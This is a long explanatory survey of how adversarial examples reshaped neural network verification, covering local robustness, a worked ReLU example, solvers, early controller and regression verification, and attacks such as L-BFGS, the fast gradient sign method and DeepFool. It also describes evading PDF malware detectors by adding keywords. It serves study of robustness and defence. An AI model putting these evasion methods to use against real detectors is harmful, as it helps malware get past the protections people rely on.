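# How adversarial examples turned neural network verification toward local robustness, 2013 to 2016

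## What it means to verify a network, and what local robustness says

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input from some set, which is usually infinite. Testing a network on ten thousand images shows only what it does on those images, while a proof also covers inputs that nobody has tried.

Before 2013 few researchers tried to prove properties of neural networks, and they worked mostly on small networks that controlled a device or predicted a quantity. They typically tried to prove that the output stayed within safe limits. Then Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network labelled correctly, changed the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and got wrong labels. They named the altered images adversarial examples. The finding suggested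 a new property to prove, which was that a network's label stays the same everywhere near a given input. Researchers call this local robustness. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, called robustness the most-studied correctness property of neural networks. It is still the standard example. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a classifier, one image and a robustness threshold to explain what a single competition problem looks like.

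### Classifiers, ReLUs and linear regions

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. For an image, the inputs are pixel intensities. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Each unit after the input layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (its bias) and applies an activation function to the result. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed during verification.

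The most important activation function here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z is positive, the unit outputs z and is called active. Otherwise, it outputs 0 and is called inactive. The last layer of a classifier outputs a score for each label, and the network assigns the label with the highest score. A regression network instead outputs the answer directly, such as a price.

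When the state of every ReLU is fixed, each active unit outputs its weighted sum and each inactive unit outputs zero, so the network computes a linear function of the input plus a constant. The inputs that produce the same pattern of states form a linear region. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues, 2016) uses the fact that each region is convex and easy to search, because each ReLU's state confines the input to one side of a flat boundary. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ patterns, and so at most 2ⁿ linear regions.

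Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a network with two inputs and three ReLUs that computes the larger of its inputs exactly:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first adds the excess of x₁ over x₂, if there is any. Bollig then keeps the layout and changes the weights and one bias. The inputs (3, 2) now give 3.049, (4, 9) give 9.026 and (4, 93) give 92.79. The network still seems to compute the maximum with small errors, but we can't tell from three evaluations how large the errors get on other inputs.

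### Stating a property

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, put every property into one form. There is a set X of inputs, a set Y of outputs, and a claim:

for every input x in X, the output f(x) lies in Y.

Albarghouthi calls the condition on the input the precondition and the condition on the output the postcondition. For some networks, these conditions are easy to write down. Bollig's first network should return the maximum, and a robot's controller should never choose "right" when there is an obstacle on the right. But nobody can define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a cat, and, as Albarghouthi points out, that is why people train a network for the job. An image classifier therefore can't be proved fully correct, so researchers have to find partial properties worth proving.

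Local robustness can be specified without defining what makes an image a cat. It requires the network to give nearby images the same label it gives a chosen image, so the same specification fits any classifier. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) give this as a reason to study robustness, arguing that finding a specification is a key challenge in verifying networks and that robustness is desirable for all of them.

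Defining "nearby" requires a measure of distance. A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a distance δ of a point. In the L∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel, so the ball is a box containing every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most δ. Liu and colleagues note that the L∞ norm is a common choice because it leads to linear constraints, as does the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all the pixels.

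These boxes contain too many images to check one by one. Bastani and colleagues used a radius of 20 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. Each pixel can then take up to 41 values, so the box around a single MNIST image can contain up to 41⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with more than 1,200 digits.

### Local robustness and the distance ρ

Write N(x) for the label that network N assigns to input x. In the definition of Katz and colleagues, N is δ-locally robust at a point x₀ when

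for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, N(x) = N(x₀).

Local robustness is a case of the general form in which X is the norm ball around x₀ and Y is the set of outputs where the label N(x₀) has the highest score.

The definition requires only that the label stay constant, so a network can satisfy it with a wrong label. If a network labels a 7 as a 1 and does the same for every nearby image, it is locally robust at that 7. *When to Trust AI* (2023), an overview of certification methods, starts from an input and its true label, and counts it as a failure if the network assigns any nearby input to another class. The two definitions agree whenever the network labels x₀ correctly.

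A fixed δ gives a yes-or-no question. One can also ask how far the constant label extends. Bastani and colleagues define the pointwise robustness of N at x₀ as

ρ(N, x₀) = inf { δ ≥ 0 : N is not δ-locally robust at x₀ },

where inf, the greatest lower bound, works as "the smallest". So ρ is the distance from x₀ to the nearest input that the network labels differently. Because a larger ball contains every smaller one, N is robust at each δ below ρ and fails at each δ above it. The quantity turns up elsewhere under other names, such as the maximum safe radius in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018).

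The idea goes back to Szegedy and colleagues, who looked for the smallest change r such that x + r is still a valid image and receives a chosen wrong label. They said r is hard to compute exactly in general, so they approximated it. They measured r by its Euclidean length, whereas Bastani and colleagues use the L∞ norm, so values of ρ from different papers are not always comparable.

N fails to be δ-locally robust at x₀ exactly when some x satisfies both ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ and N(x) ≠ N(x₀). Such an x is a counterexample in verification and an adversarial example to an attacker. Treating the two as the same assumes, though the formula doesn't state it, that N labels x₀ correctly and that δ is small enough for a person to give every point within δ of x₀ the same label.

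Granting both, "does an adversarial example exist within δ?" and "are there none?" are the same question with the answers swapped. They call for very different evidence, though. A single input settles the first, since anyone can run it through the network and look at the label, and its distance from x₀ is then an upper bound on ρ. The second takes an argument about the whole ball, and if the argument succeeds, δ is a lower bound on ρ. (A search that finds nothing supplies neither.)

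### A network small enough to solve by hand

Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, illustrate robustness with a one-input ReLU network that keeps its label on the interval from −1 to 1 but not on the interval from −1 to 2. Its label changes once, at 4/3, and never changes back. A network with a slightly more awkward shape is more useful for comparing methods. Let the input x range from −10 to 10, and let four hidden ReLUs feed the output

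g(x) = 3.5 − 0.25 ReLU(x + 10) − 3.25 ReLU(−x − 1) + 6 ReLU(−x − 1.5) − 2.75 ReLU(−x − 2).

The label is A when g(x) is positive and B otherwise. This fits the definition of a classifier if A has the score g(x), B has the constant score 0, and ties go to B. Since there is only one input, the distance between x and x₀ is |x − x₀| in every norm.

At x = 0, the first ReLU receives 10 and returns 10. The other three receive −1, −1.5 and −2 and each return 0. So g(0) = 3.5 − 0.25 × 10 = 1, and the label is A.

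The term ReLU(x + 10) equals x + 10 over the whole range. The other three ReLUs switch at −1, −1.5 and −2, which leaves four linear regions between −3 and 3:

| Inputs | Active, besides ReLU(x + 10) | g(x) | Where the label is B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 to −2 | ReLU(−x − 1), ReLU(−x − 1.5), ReLU(−x − 2) | 0.75 − 0.25x | nowhere |
| −2 to −1.5 | ReLU(−x − 1), ReLU(−x − 1.5) | −4.75 − 3x | −19/12 to −1.5 |
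| −1.5 to −1 | ReLU(−x − 1) | 4.25 + 3x | −1.5 to −17/12 |
| −1 to 3 | none | 1 − 0.25x | nowhere |

Between −1.5 and −1, g(x) = 3.5 − 0.25(x + 10) − 3.25(−x − 1), which simplifies to 4.25 + 3x. This is zero or negative when x ≤ −17/12, about −1.417. Below −1.5, ReLU(−x − 1.5) switches on and adds −6x − 9, which changes the slope from 3 to −3. The sum is then −4.75 − 3x, which is zero or negative when x ≥ −19/12, about −1.583. No ReLU switches below −3 or above 3, so the formula on each side holds out to −10 or 10. On the left, 0.75 − 0.25x is positive throughout. On the right, 1 − 0.25x reaches zero at x = 4 and is negative from there to 10.

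The label is therefore B on two intervals, from −19/12 to −17/12 and from 4 upward. The nearest B to x = 0 is at −17/12, and

ρ(N, 0) = 17/12 ≈ 1.417.

The change at 4 resembles an ordinary border between two classes. The other B interval is a pocket one sixth of a unit wide, with label A on both sides, where g dips only to −0.25. If a person would call everything within 2 of zero an A, every input in the pocket is an adversarial example. The definition of ρ uses the closest B, whether or not it is an adversarial example.

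### Solvers, soundness and completeness

Software for this kind of problem builds on two sorts of solver. A linear program (LP) is the problem of minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, and LP solvers handle it efficiently. Finding the nearest B within one linear region is a problem of this sort. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic. Such a formula may include the word "or", which is what a ReLU needs. Bollig writes a ReLU with input z and output y as

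(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z),

joins one such formula for every unit, and proves that an algorithm can always decide whether the result has a solution.

To check robustness, Katz and colleagues have their solver search for a counterexample. They give it a description of the network, the constraint ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, and the requirement that x receive a label other than N(x₀). If the solver shows that no such x exists, the network is δ-locally robust at x₀. The 2026 competition follows the same convention. Each specification describes a counterexample, and a verifier proves the property by showing that no input fits the description.

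For the network above, the query at x₀ = 0 and δ = 1 has no solution, because g(x) = 1 − 0.25x is at least 0.75 between −1 and 1. At δ = 1.5, it has a solution at x = −1.5. Katz and colleagues point out that repeated queries can approximate the largest safe δ by binary search. The network is robust at 1.25 and 1.375 but not at 1.4375, so after five queries we know that ρ lies between 1.375 and 1.4375.

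A solver that splits every "or" into its two cases may have to solve up to 2ⁿ linear problems for n ReLUs. Only four of the small network's 16 conceivable patterns matter, but there is no guarantee that so few will matter in other networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

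Many verifiers approximate to save time, and the terms "sound" and "complete" describe what they still guarantee. A verifier is sound if it never declares a property true when it is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query with a proof or a genuine counterexample. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use "complete" more loosely, for a verifier that returns "true" whenever the property holds. They observe that a plain search for adversarial examples then qualifies, provided it returns "true" whenever it finds none. Their definition is consistent, but the stricter one is closer to what people want from a proof tool.

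The competition's scoring shows how much the field values soundness. Ladner and colleagues report that a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. When two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must provide a counterexample, which the organisers then run through the network. Even a sound verifier usually reasons about exact real numbers, while a deployed network rounds its arithmetic. Szász and colleagues show that a proof for exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network.

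Interval arithmetic on the small network shows how a verifier can be sound without being complete. The network is robust at δ = 1.25, because the lowest value of g between −1.25 and 1.25 is 0.5. Interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU separately. ReLU(x + 10) is at most 11.25, ReLU(−x − 1) is at most 0.25, and the other two are 0, so g is at least 3.5 − 0.25 × 11.25 − 3.25 × 0.25 = −0.125. This bound is correct, but because it is negative, it doesn't rule out label B. It is too low because it evaluates the first ReLU at x = 1.25 and the second at x = −1.25, and x can't have both values at once. If the interval is split at −1, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.4375 on the left piece and 0.6875 on the right, which proves that the label is A throughout.

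## What was verified before adversarial examples: controllers and regression networks

Before 2013, the specification was the easy part of verifying controllers and regression networks, because the engineers who built the machine around the network already knew which outputs were acceptable.

### Aircraft software

Aviation authorities examine flight software closely before approving it, and neural networks had a reputation for unpredictable behaviour. To address this concern, Zakrzewski (2001), in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, proposed a proof method for networks that replace large look-up tables. A patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software* (2002), gives the details, using a fuel gauge as the running example. The network takes three coefficients describing the plane of the fuel's surface and outputs the quantity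 of fuel in the tank. Zakrzewski wanted to prove that, for every input the table accepts, the network's output differs from the table's by no more than a stated error.

The method starts by running the network on a regular grid of test points. It also needs a Lipschitz constant K, a limit on how steeply the output can change, which Zakrzewski calculates from the weights:

|f(v) − f(z)| ≤ K‖v − z‖ for any two inputs v and z.

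Take a network with one input and two neighbouring test points a distance d apart, where the outputs are y₁ and y₂. Starting from either point, the output can't rise or fall faster than K allows. Averaging the limits from the two points gives, for every x between them,

(y₁ + y₂)/2 − Kd/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ (y₁ + y₂)/2 + Kd/2.

If the bounds are too loose, a finer grid tightens them. Zakrzewski bounds the error against the table in a similar way, but also uses the gradients of both functions at the test points.

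The same inequality applies to the small classifier from the previous section, whose score g has a steepest slope of 3, so K = 3. Test points at −1, 0 and 1 aren't enough to prove that the label is A between −1 and 1, because the lower bound on the left half is negative, at (1.25 + 1)/2 − 1.5 = −0.375. With points half a unit apart, the four lower bounds are 0.4375, 0.3125, 0.1875 and 0.0625. All are positive, which proves 1-local robustness at x = 0. The mathematics for a small robustness proof therefore existed by 2001, although Zakrzewski applied it to fuel measurement.

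Testing a network on a grid of inputs would not have carried over to images. A grid with 100 steps along each of three inputs has about a million points, but a grid over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image would have far too many to test.

The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the reference. In a harder version of the problem, the network estimates fuel mass from noisy sensor readings, and a computer simulation of the tank supplies the reference values. Zakrzewski warns that if the simulation is inaccurate, the network will be too.

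NASA engineers working on adaptive flight control relied on testing instead. Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, describe a network, trained in advance and then frozen, that approximated 26 stability and control coefficients for an F-15B aircraft. Each coefficient depended on three to five variables, such as speed, altitude and angle of attack. The engineers were to check that every output fell within a valid range, and could "clip" any that didn't to the nearest limit. They also tested the network between its training points to look for unexpected jumps. In the sample data, the training set has sideslip angles of 2, 5 and 7.5, and the test set has 3.5 and 6.25. Such tests examine the network's behaviour near known inputs, but they can miss a jump between two test points.

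### The robot arm

Later verification papers usually cite a case study in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) as the beginning of the field. Pulina and Tacchella trained a network to predict the position of the tip of a PUMA 500 industrial arm along one axis, in metres, from the angles of the arm's six joints. The network had three hidden neurons and one output, with 25 weights and biases in total. The 141 training examples came from a simulator, and in all of them the tip lay between −0.35 m and 0.35 m, the range that Pulina and Tacchella considered safe.

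They called the network safe if

for every input x in the domain, l ≤ f(x) ≤ h,

where l and h are the safety limits. This is an output-range property. In the general form from the previous section, X is the whole input domain and Y is the interval from l to h. No particular input plays a special part, whereas local robustness always starts from one.

The hidden neurons used the logistic function σ(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ), an S-shaped curve. Exact reasoning about such functions is undecidable in general, so Pulina and Tacchella covered the curve with a row of boxes, each of width p. The slope of σ is never more than 1/4, so a box of height p/4 can contain the curve across its width. The boxes turned the network into a combination of linear constraints, and the solver HySAT could then search for an input whose output might leave the safe range.

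If HySAT finds no out-of-range output, the real network is safe, because the boxes contain every value the curve can take. If it finds one, the tool runs a corresponding input through the real network. If the real output is also out of range, the network is unsafe. Otherwise the boxes were too coarse, and the tool divides p by 1.1 and tries again.

The network failed the test that Pulina and Tacchella had set for it. They then widened the range until they got a proof:

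| Range checked (m) | Result | Rounds | Total time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.35 to 0.35 | unsafe | 8 | 1.95 |
| −0.45 to 0.45 | unsafe | 9 | 3.15 |
| −0.55 to 0.55 | unsafe | 12 | 6.87 |
| −0.575 to 0.575 | safe | 11 | 6.16 |
| −0.60 to 0.60 | safe | 1 | 0.79 |

Kuper (2016), in *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, writes that the approach could prove the network safe, but it could do so only for a range 64% wider than the one wanted.

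Pulina and Tacchella had also estimated the network's accuracy by leaving out one example at a time, training on the rest and predicting the missing one. The largest error was 0.123 m. Since the true positions never passed 0.35 m, none of those predictions can have passed 0.473 m. Yet the verifier found inputs that pushed the output beyond 0.55 m. The network did well on held-out data but badly on other inputs. Szegedy and colleagues would find the same problem in image classifiers, though there the bad inputs were very close to correctly classified ones.

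To repair the network, Pulina and Tacchella took inputs where the coarse boxes had raised a false alarm, added them to the training set and retrained. This brought the provable range down to ±0.45 m when the network's own outputs were used as labels, and to ±0.355 m after two rounds with correct positions from the simulator. For comparison, they also trained ten networks in the second round with one random extra example each, and those reached between ±0.40 m and ±0.56 m.

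Kuper found the property "kind of boring", since a programmer can clamp the output to the permitted range, as the NASA engineers did. A clamped output can still be wrong. At one of the inputs used for repair, the simulated tip position was 0.17 m, but the network's output was 0.484 m. Clamping would reduce that to 0.35 m, still 0.18 m off. Checking Zakrzewski's accuracy property would reveal this error, but requires a trusted answer for every input.

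### What a network with three hidden neurons can show

One small case study can show that a method works at all, and any counterexample it produces holds for the network studied, but it provides little evidence about larger networks. Pulina and Tacchella varied the range and precision of the boxes, but not the number of neurons. Increasing the precision alone made verification much slower. For the easy range of ±0.65 m, HySAT needed 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, about 30 seconds with p = 0.05, and about 27 hours with p = 0.005.

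Pulina and Tacchella described their work as the first formal verification of this kind of machine-learning technique, as far as they knew. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) also calls it the first formal verification method for neural networks. Whether it was first depends on what counts as formal, since Zakrzewski had published guaranteed bounds nine years earlier. *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis* (De Weerdt, Chu and Mulder, 2009) had also bounded a network's highest output, by splitting the input box and discarding pieces that could not contain the maximum. Its aim was to find the best action in reinforcement learning, where a network estimates the future reward of each action, rather than to verify safety. Pulina and Tacchella added a logical solver and a loop that refines the approximation when the solver raises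 a false alarm.

In a follow-up, Pulina and Tacchella (2012) compared the SMT solvers of the day on problems of this type, using networks with up to 20 hidden neurons, according to Urban and Miné. Later papers are sometimes confused about the size of these early networks. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) credits the 2010 method with six neurons, three of them hidden. The hidden count is right, but the whole network has ten neurons if the inputs are counted and four if they aren't. Six matches the number of inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues) gives a limit of 20 hidden nodes, which fits the 2012 comparison but not the 2010 robot arm, though the networks were tiny in both cases.

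Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) make a more consequential error about the property in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. They say that the 2010 system was the first to demonstrate that a network's output class is constant across a chosen neighbourhood. The network in that system returns a position in metres rather than a class, and the property covers the entire input domain rather than a neighbourhood. Kuper correctly describes it as a range property on a regression task.

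Still, the two properties are mathematically close. For a classifier with two labels and a single score, the label is constant as long as the score stays on one side of zero, and a range checker could test that on a small box as easily as on a large one. The method could therefore probably have done what Goodfellow and Papernot describe, but Pulina and Tacchella had no reason to try it on a robot arm.

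Pulina and Tacchella's follow-up came closer to local robustness. Kuper, after a quick look at it, mentions a property called "local safety", which seemed to require that an input close to a training example produce an output close to that example's output. If that reading is right, Pulina and Tacchella were already studying how networks behave near a known input before Szegedy and colleagues published. However, the network in the new case study still output numbers, predicting internal forces and torques from the positions and velocities of a robot's joints.

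### A controller and its physics

Work on verifying controllers continued after adversarial examples were discovered. In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2015), Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues studied a network that balances a pole on a moving cart, a standard exercise in control. They cite none of the work on adversarial examples. The network receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and it returns the force to apply to the cart. Scheibler and colleagues draw it with two hidden layers but don't state the number of neurons. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, gives 26 nodes.

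Bounding the network's output would not be enough for the cart and pole, because a force that is acceptable by itself can still topple the pole a moment later. The proof therefore has to include the cart's physics. Scheibler and colleagues used bounded model checking. They wrote out the network and the equations of motion once for each 20-millisecond time step, linked the copies, and used an SMT solver called iSAT3 to check which states the system could reach within a fixed number of steps.

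A direct translation could handle only a few steps. Checking a simple property, about which states could follow from a given range of starting states, took 660 seconds for three steps and exceeded the 900-second limit for four. Checking a more complex property, whether the system could reach a particular set of states, timed out at three steps. Scheibler and colleagues then gave the solver special functions that computed the network and the physics directly, without hundreds of intermediate variables. With these functions, the solver handled 500 steps of the simple property in 75 seconds and ten steps of the complex one in under two seconds.

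*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) says that Scheibler and colleagues tried to verify properties "without success". The timings don't support that, although 500 steps cover only ten seconds of balancing and ten steps only a fifth of a second. Scheibler and colleagues themselves concluded that they could handle only short time spans and very basic safety properties, and that verifying such controllers remained an unsolved problem.

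### Why these specifications don't fit images

In each of these projects, something outside the network defined its correct behavior. For Zakrzewski it was a fuel table, for Pulina and Tacchella it was the arm's safe region, and for Scheibler and colleagues it was the equations of a falling pole. Pulina and Tacchella suggested similar uses, such as keeping a drug dose between a minimum and a maximum.

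It also helped that the networks had only a few inputs, each a quantity like an angle or a speed, for which an engineer could name a lowest and a highest value. Together, these ranges formed a box that reasonably described the situations the machine might meet.

The corresponding box for an MNIST image lets each of its 784 pixels range from black to white. Nearly every image in this box is visual noise with no correct label. Bounding the output doesn't help either, because a digit classifier always returns a digit from 0 to 9, so proving that it does is useless, and its scores have no physical unit from which to derive a safe limit.

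This difficulty also arises with networks that aren't classifiers. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) worked on networks that turn camera images into information for steering a vehicle. They found it so hard to write constraints specifying which images a property should cover that they tried to learn the condition instead.

In September 2016, Kuper wrote that it wasn't clear what safety would mean for a classification task, and suggested that something like local safety might be a good place to start. A few weeks later, Huang and colleagues posted a method that searches for adversarial images near a given image. In *Thoughts on "Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks"*, Kuper welcomed robustness as an "interesting" property at last.

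## Attack experiments, 2013 to 2016: showing that adversarial examples exist

Three years of experiments had already shown that image classifiers lacked robustness when Kuper called the property interesting. Each experiment used an attack, a procedure that searches for an adversarial example but may miss one that exists. Some attacks limit how far the input may move and try to make the classifier's answer as wrong as possible. If they succeed, the classifier is not δ-locally robust at that input. Other attacks look for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, to estimate ρ.

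### Spam filters and malware detectors

People were fooling classifiers well before 2013. Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017) dates the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied spam filters, followed soon afterwards by Lowd and Meek. Both groups found that a few well-chosen changes could get an email past a linear filter while leaving the message readable.

In work that they presented at a conference in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, gave a general method for any classifier with a differentiable score. The score g(x) is positive for a malicious input and negative for a legitimate one. Starting from a malicious input x⁰, the attacker tries to

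minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d measures distance and d_max is the attacker's budget. The attack uses gradient descent. It computes the direction in which g falls fastest, takes a small step that way, goes back to the edge of the permitted region if the step went too far, and repeats.

Biggio and colleagues first tried their attack on MNIST digits, against a linear support vector machine (a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the pixels with a threshold). The attack altered an image of a 3 until the classifier labelled it 7, though the altered image looked only slightly like a 7.

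Biggio and colleagues mainly attacked software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. Removing parts of a PDF can corrupt it, so they let the attacker only add keywords. With 5 to 10 additions, the attack almost always got past a linear detector. An attacker who couldn't inspect the detector did nearly as well by training a copy on 100 files labeled with the detector's answers, then attacking the copy. Neural networks seemed much harder to fool at first only because their scores were almost flat over large areas, which gave gradient descent no direction to follow. The attack did better once the researchers added a term that pulled each file toward known legitimate ones.

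A malicious PDF is still malware after gaining ten keywords, so the detector's answer was wrong. But the result didn't conflict with people's expectation that two nearly identical images would get the same label.

### The search for invisible changes

Szegedy and colleagues tested that expectation directly. For an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, and a chosen wrong label l, they posed the problem

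minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ,

where f(x) is the label the network assigns. The second condition, the "box constraint", keeps every pixel between black and white. The first is awkward for an optimiser, because a label jumps from one value to another and gives no hint of which way to go. They therefore replaced it with the network's loss, a continuous quantity that falls as the network comes to favour l:

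minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

They solved this with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, and repeated it for different values of c. Raising c favours a shorter r, but if c is too large the label may not change. Szegedy and colleagues say they searched for the smallest c that changes the label, which seems to be a slip, because a small c allows r to be longer than necessary. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the search more clearly, as one for the c that yields the closest adversarial example. The result is still approximate, because a neural network's loss is not convex and the optimiser can settle on an r that isn't the shortest.

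They ran the attack on several small MNIST classifiers, on AlexNet (a network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection), and on a network with about a billion parameters trained on YouTube images. It succeeded on every image they tried. They measured distortion as the root mean square of the pixel changes. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the average distortion was 0.058, or about 15 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. For AlexNet, it was 0.0065 over 64 images, less than two levels. In the AlexNet examples they printed, the network labelled every altered image as an ostrich.

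Random changes did far less harm, so the harm depended on the direction of the change. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, made the digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

They then asked whether the failures were peculiar to one network. They split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained two networks on the first half and one on the second, and altered test images until one of the first pair misclassified all of them. When they gave the same images to the other networks, the error rates were:

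| Images shown | Different layer sizes, same training half | Same layer sizes, other training half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered by about 0.06 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Same alterations, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the smallest distortion, few adversarial examples carried over to a network that had seen none of the same training images. This is unsurprising because an attack that minimises distance stops just past the first network's boundary, and a second network's boundary will be in a slightly different place. Larger distortions in the same direction fooled both networks. Szegedy and colleagues had no explanation for this, though they computed limits on how much each layer could magnify a change.

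### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that needs only a weighted sum. Let a linear classifier compute w·x, and add a change η to the input. The result is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

If no pixel may change by more than ε, the largest increase in the weighted sum comes from raising every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by ε. This perturbation is η = ε sign(w). With n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, it increases the sum by εmn, which grows with n even when ε stays fixed.

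Suppose an MNIST classifier has 784 weights, each either 0.05 or −0.05, and gives an image a score of 2. A score below zero would mean the other label. The product mn is 39.2, so changing each pixel by 2/39.2 ≈ 0.051, or 13 levels out of 255, brings the score to zero if every change has the sign that lowers the score. For this linear classifier, 0.051 is also the exact value of ρ in the L∞ norm. If the signs are random instead, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.07. This is smaller by a factor of √784 = 28, which explains how a classifier can tolerate noise and still fail under a change of the same size in the right direction. For an image with a hundred times as many pixels, the change needed per pixel would be a hundred times smaller, provided the weights kept the same average size.

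Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough. Designers choose ReLUs and similar units because nearly linear behaviour makes training easier. If so, an attacker can treat the network as linear around x and apply the same rule:

η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the loss that training minimises, θ stands for the weights and biases, and y is the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The rule, called the fast gradient sign method, keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. It needs a single pass of backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, whereas L-BFGS solves a series of optimisation problems for each image.

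With ε = 0.25, the fast gradient sign method raised the error of a linear MNIST classifier to 99.9%. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a similar network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1. A change of 0.25 is 64 levels out of 255, which is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended using such a large change by arguing that MNIST pixels essentially mean "ink" or "no ink" and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

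#### How well the linear explanation holds up

The argument clearly holds for linear classifiers. A linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% wrong after the attack. The argument also partly explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, changing an input in the same direction should hurt them all, and they should make the same mistakes. When the maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

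Whether linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples in deep networks is less clear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured exactly where a network's linear regions begin and end along a line through the input. The original image and its adversarial version were in different regions, and the network was less linear in the attack's direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since a function can cross many linear regions and still be roughly linear overall, but the extra nonlinearity in the attack's direction is hard to reconcile with a network that is "too linear". The attack works whenever the gradient at x gives a harmful direction, whether or not linearity is the main cause.

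Researchers still debate why adversarial examples exist. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call their origin mysterious and list several rival accounts. In their own geometric account, the images that a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class spread across about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of a class spread across about 20. Almost any picture is therefore close to one that the network would confidently classify as a cat.

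#### Training on the attack

Because the method took little computation, Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new adversarial examples throughout training. They weighted the loss equally between each original image and its altered version. The error of a maxout network on ordinary MNIST test images fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.782% over five runs. Error on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size had little effect, leaving that error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise.

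The 17.9% error rate was measured with the same one-step attack used in training. That attack failed on the other 82.1% of images, but a different attack might have succeeded.

### Estimating the smallest change

In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) set out to measure robustness, defined as ρ in the Euclidean norm. For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b with two labels, ρ is the distance from x to a flat boundary, |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. For a network, DeepFool treats the function as linear around the current point, moves to where the boundary would then be, and repeats until the label changes, usually in fewer than three steps. With more than two labels, each step goes to the nearest of the estimated boundaries.

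They compared it with the two earlier attacks, dividing the length of each change by the length of the image:

| Network and images | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.8 s) | 0.047 (0.08 s) | not reported |

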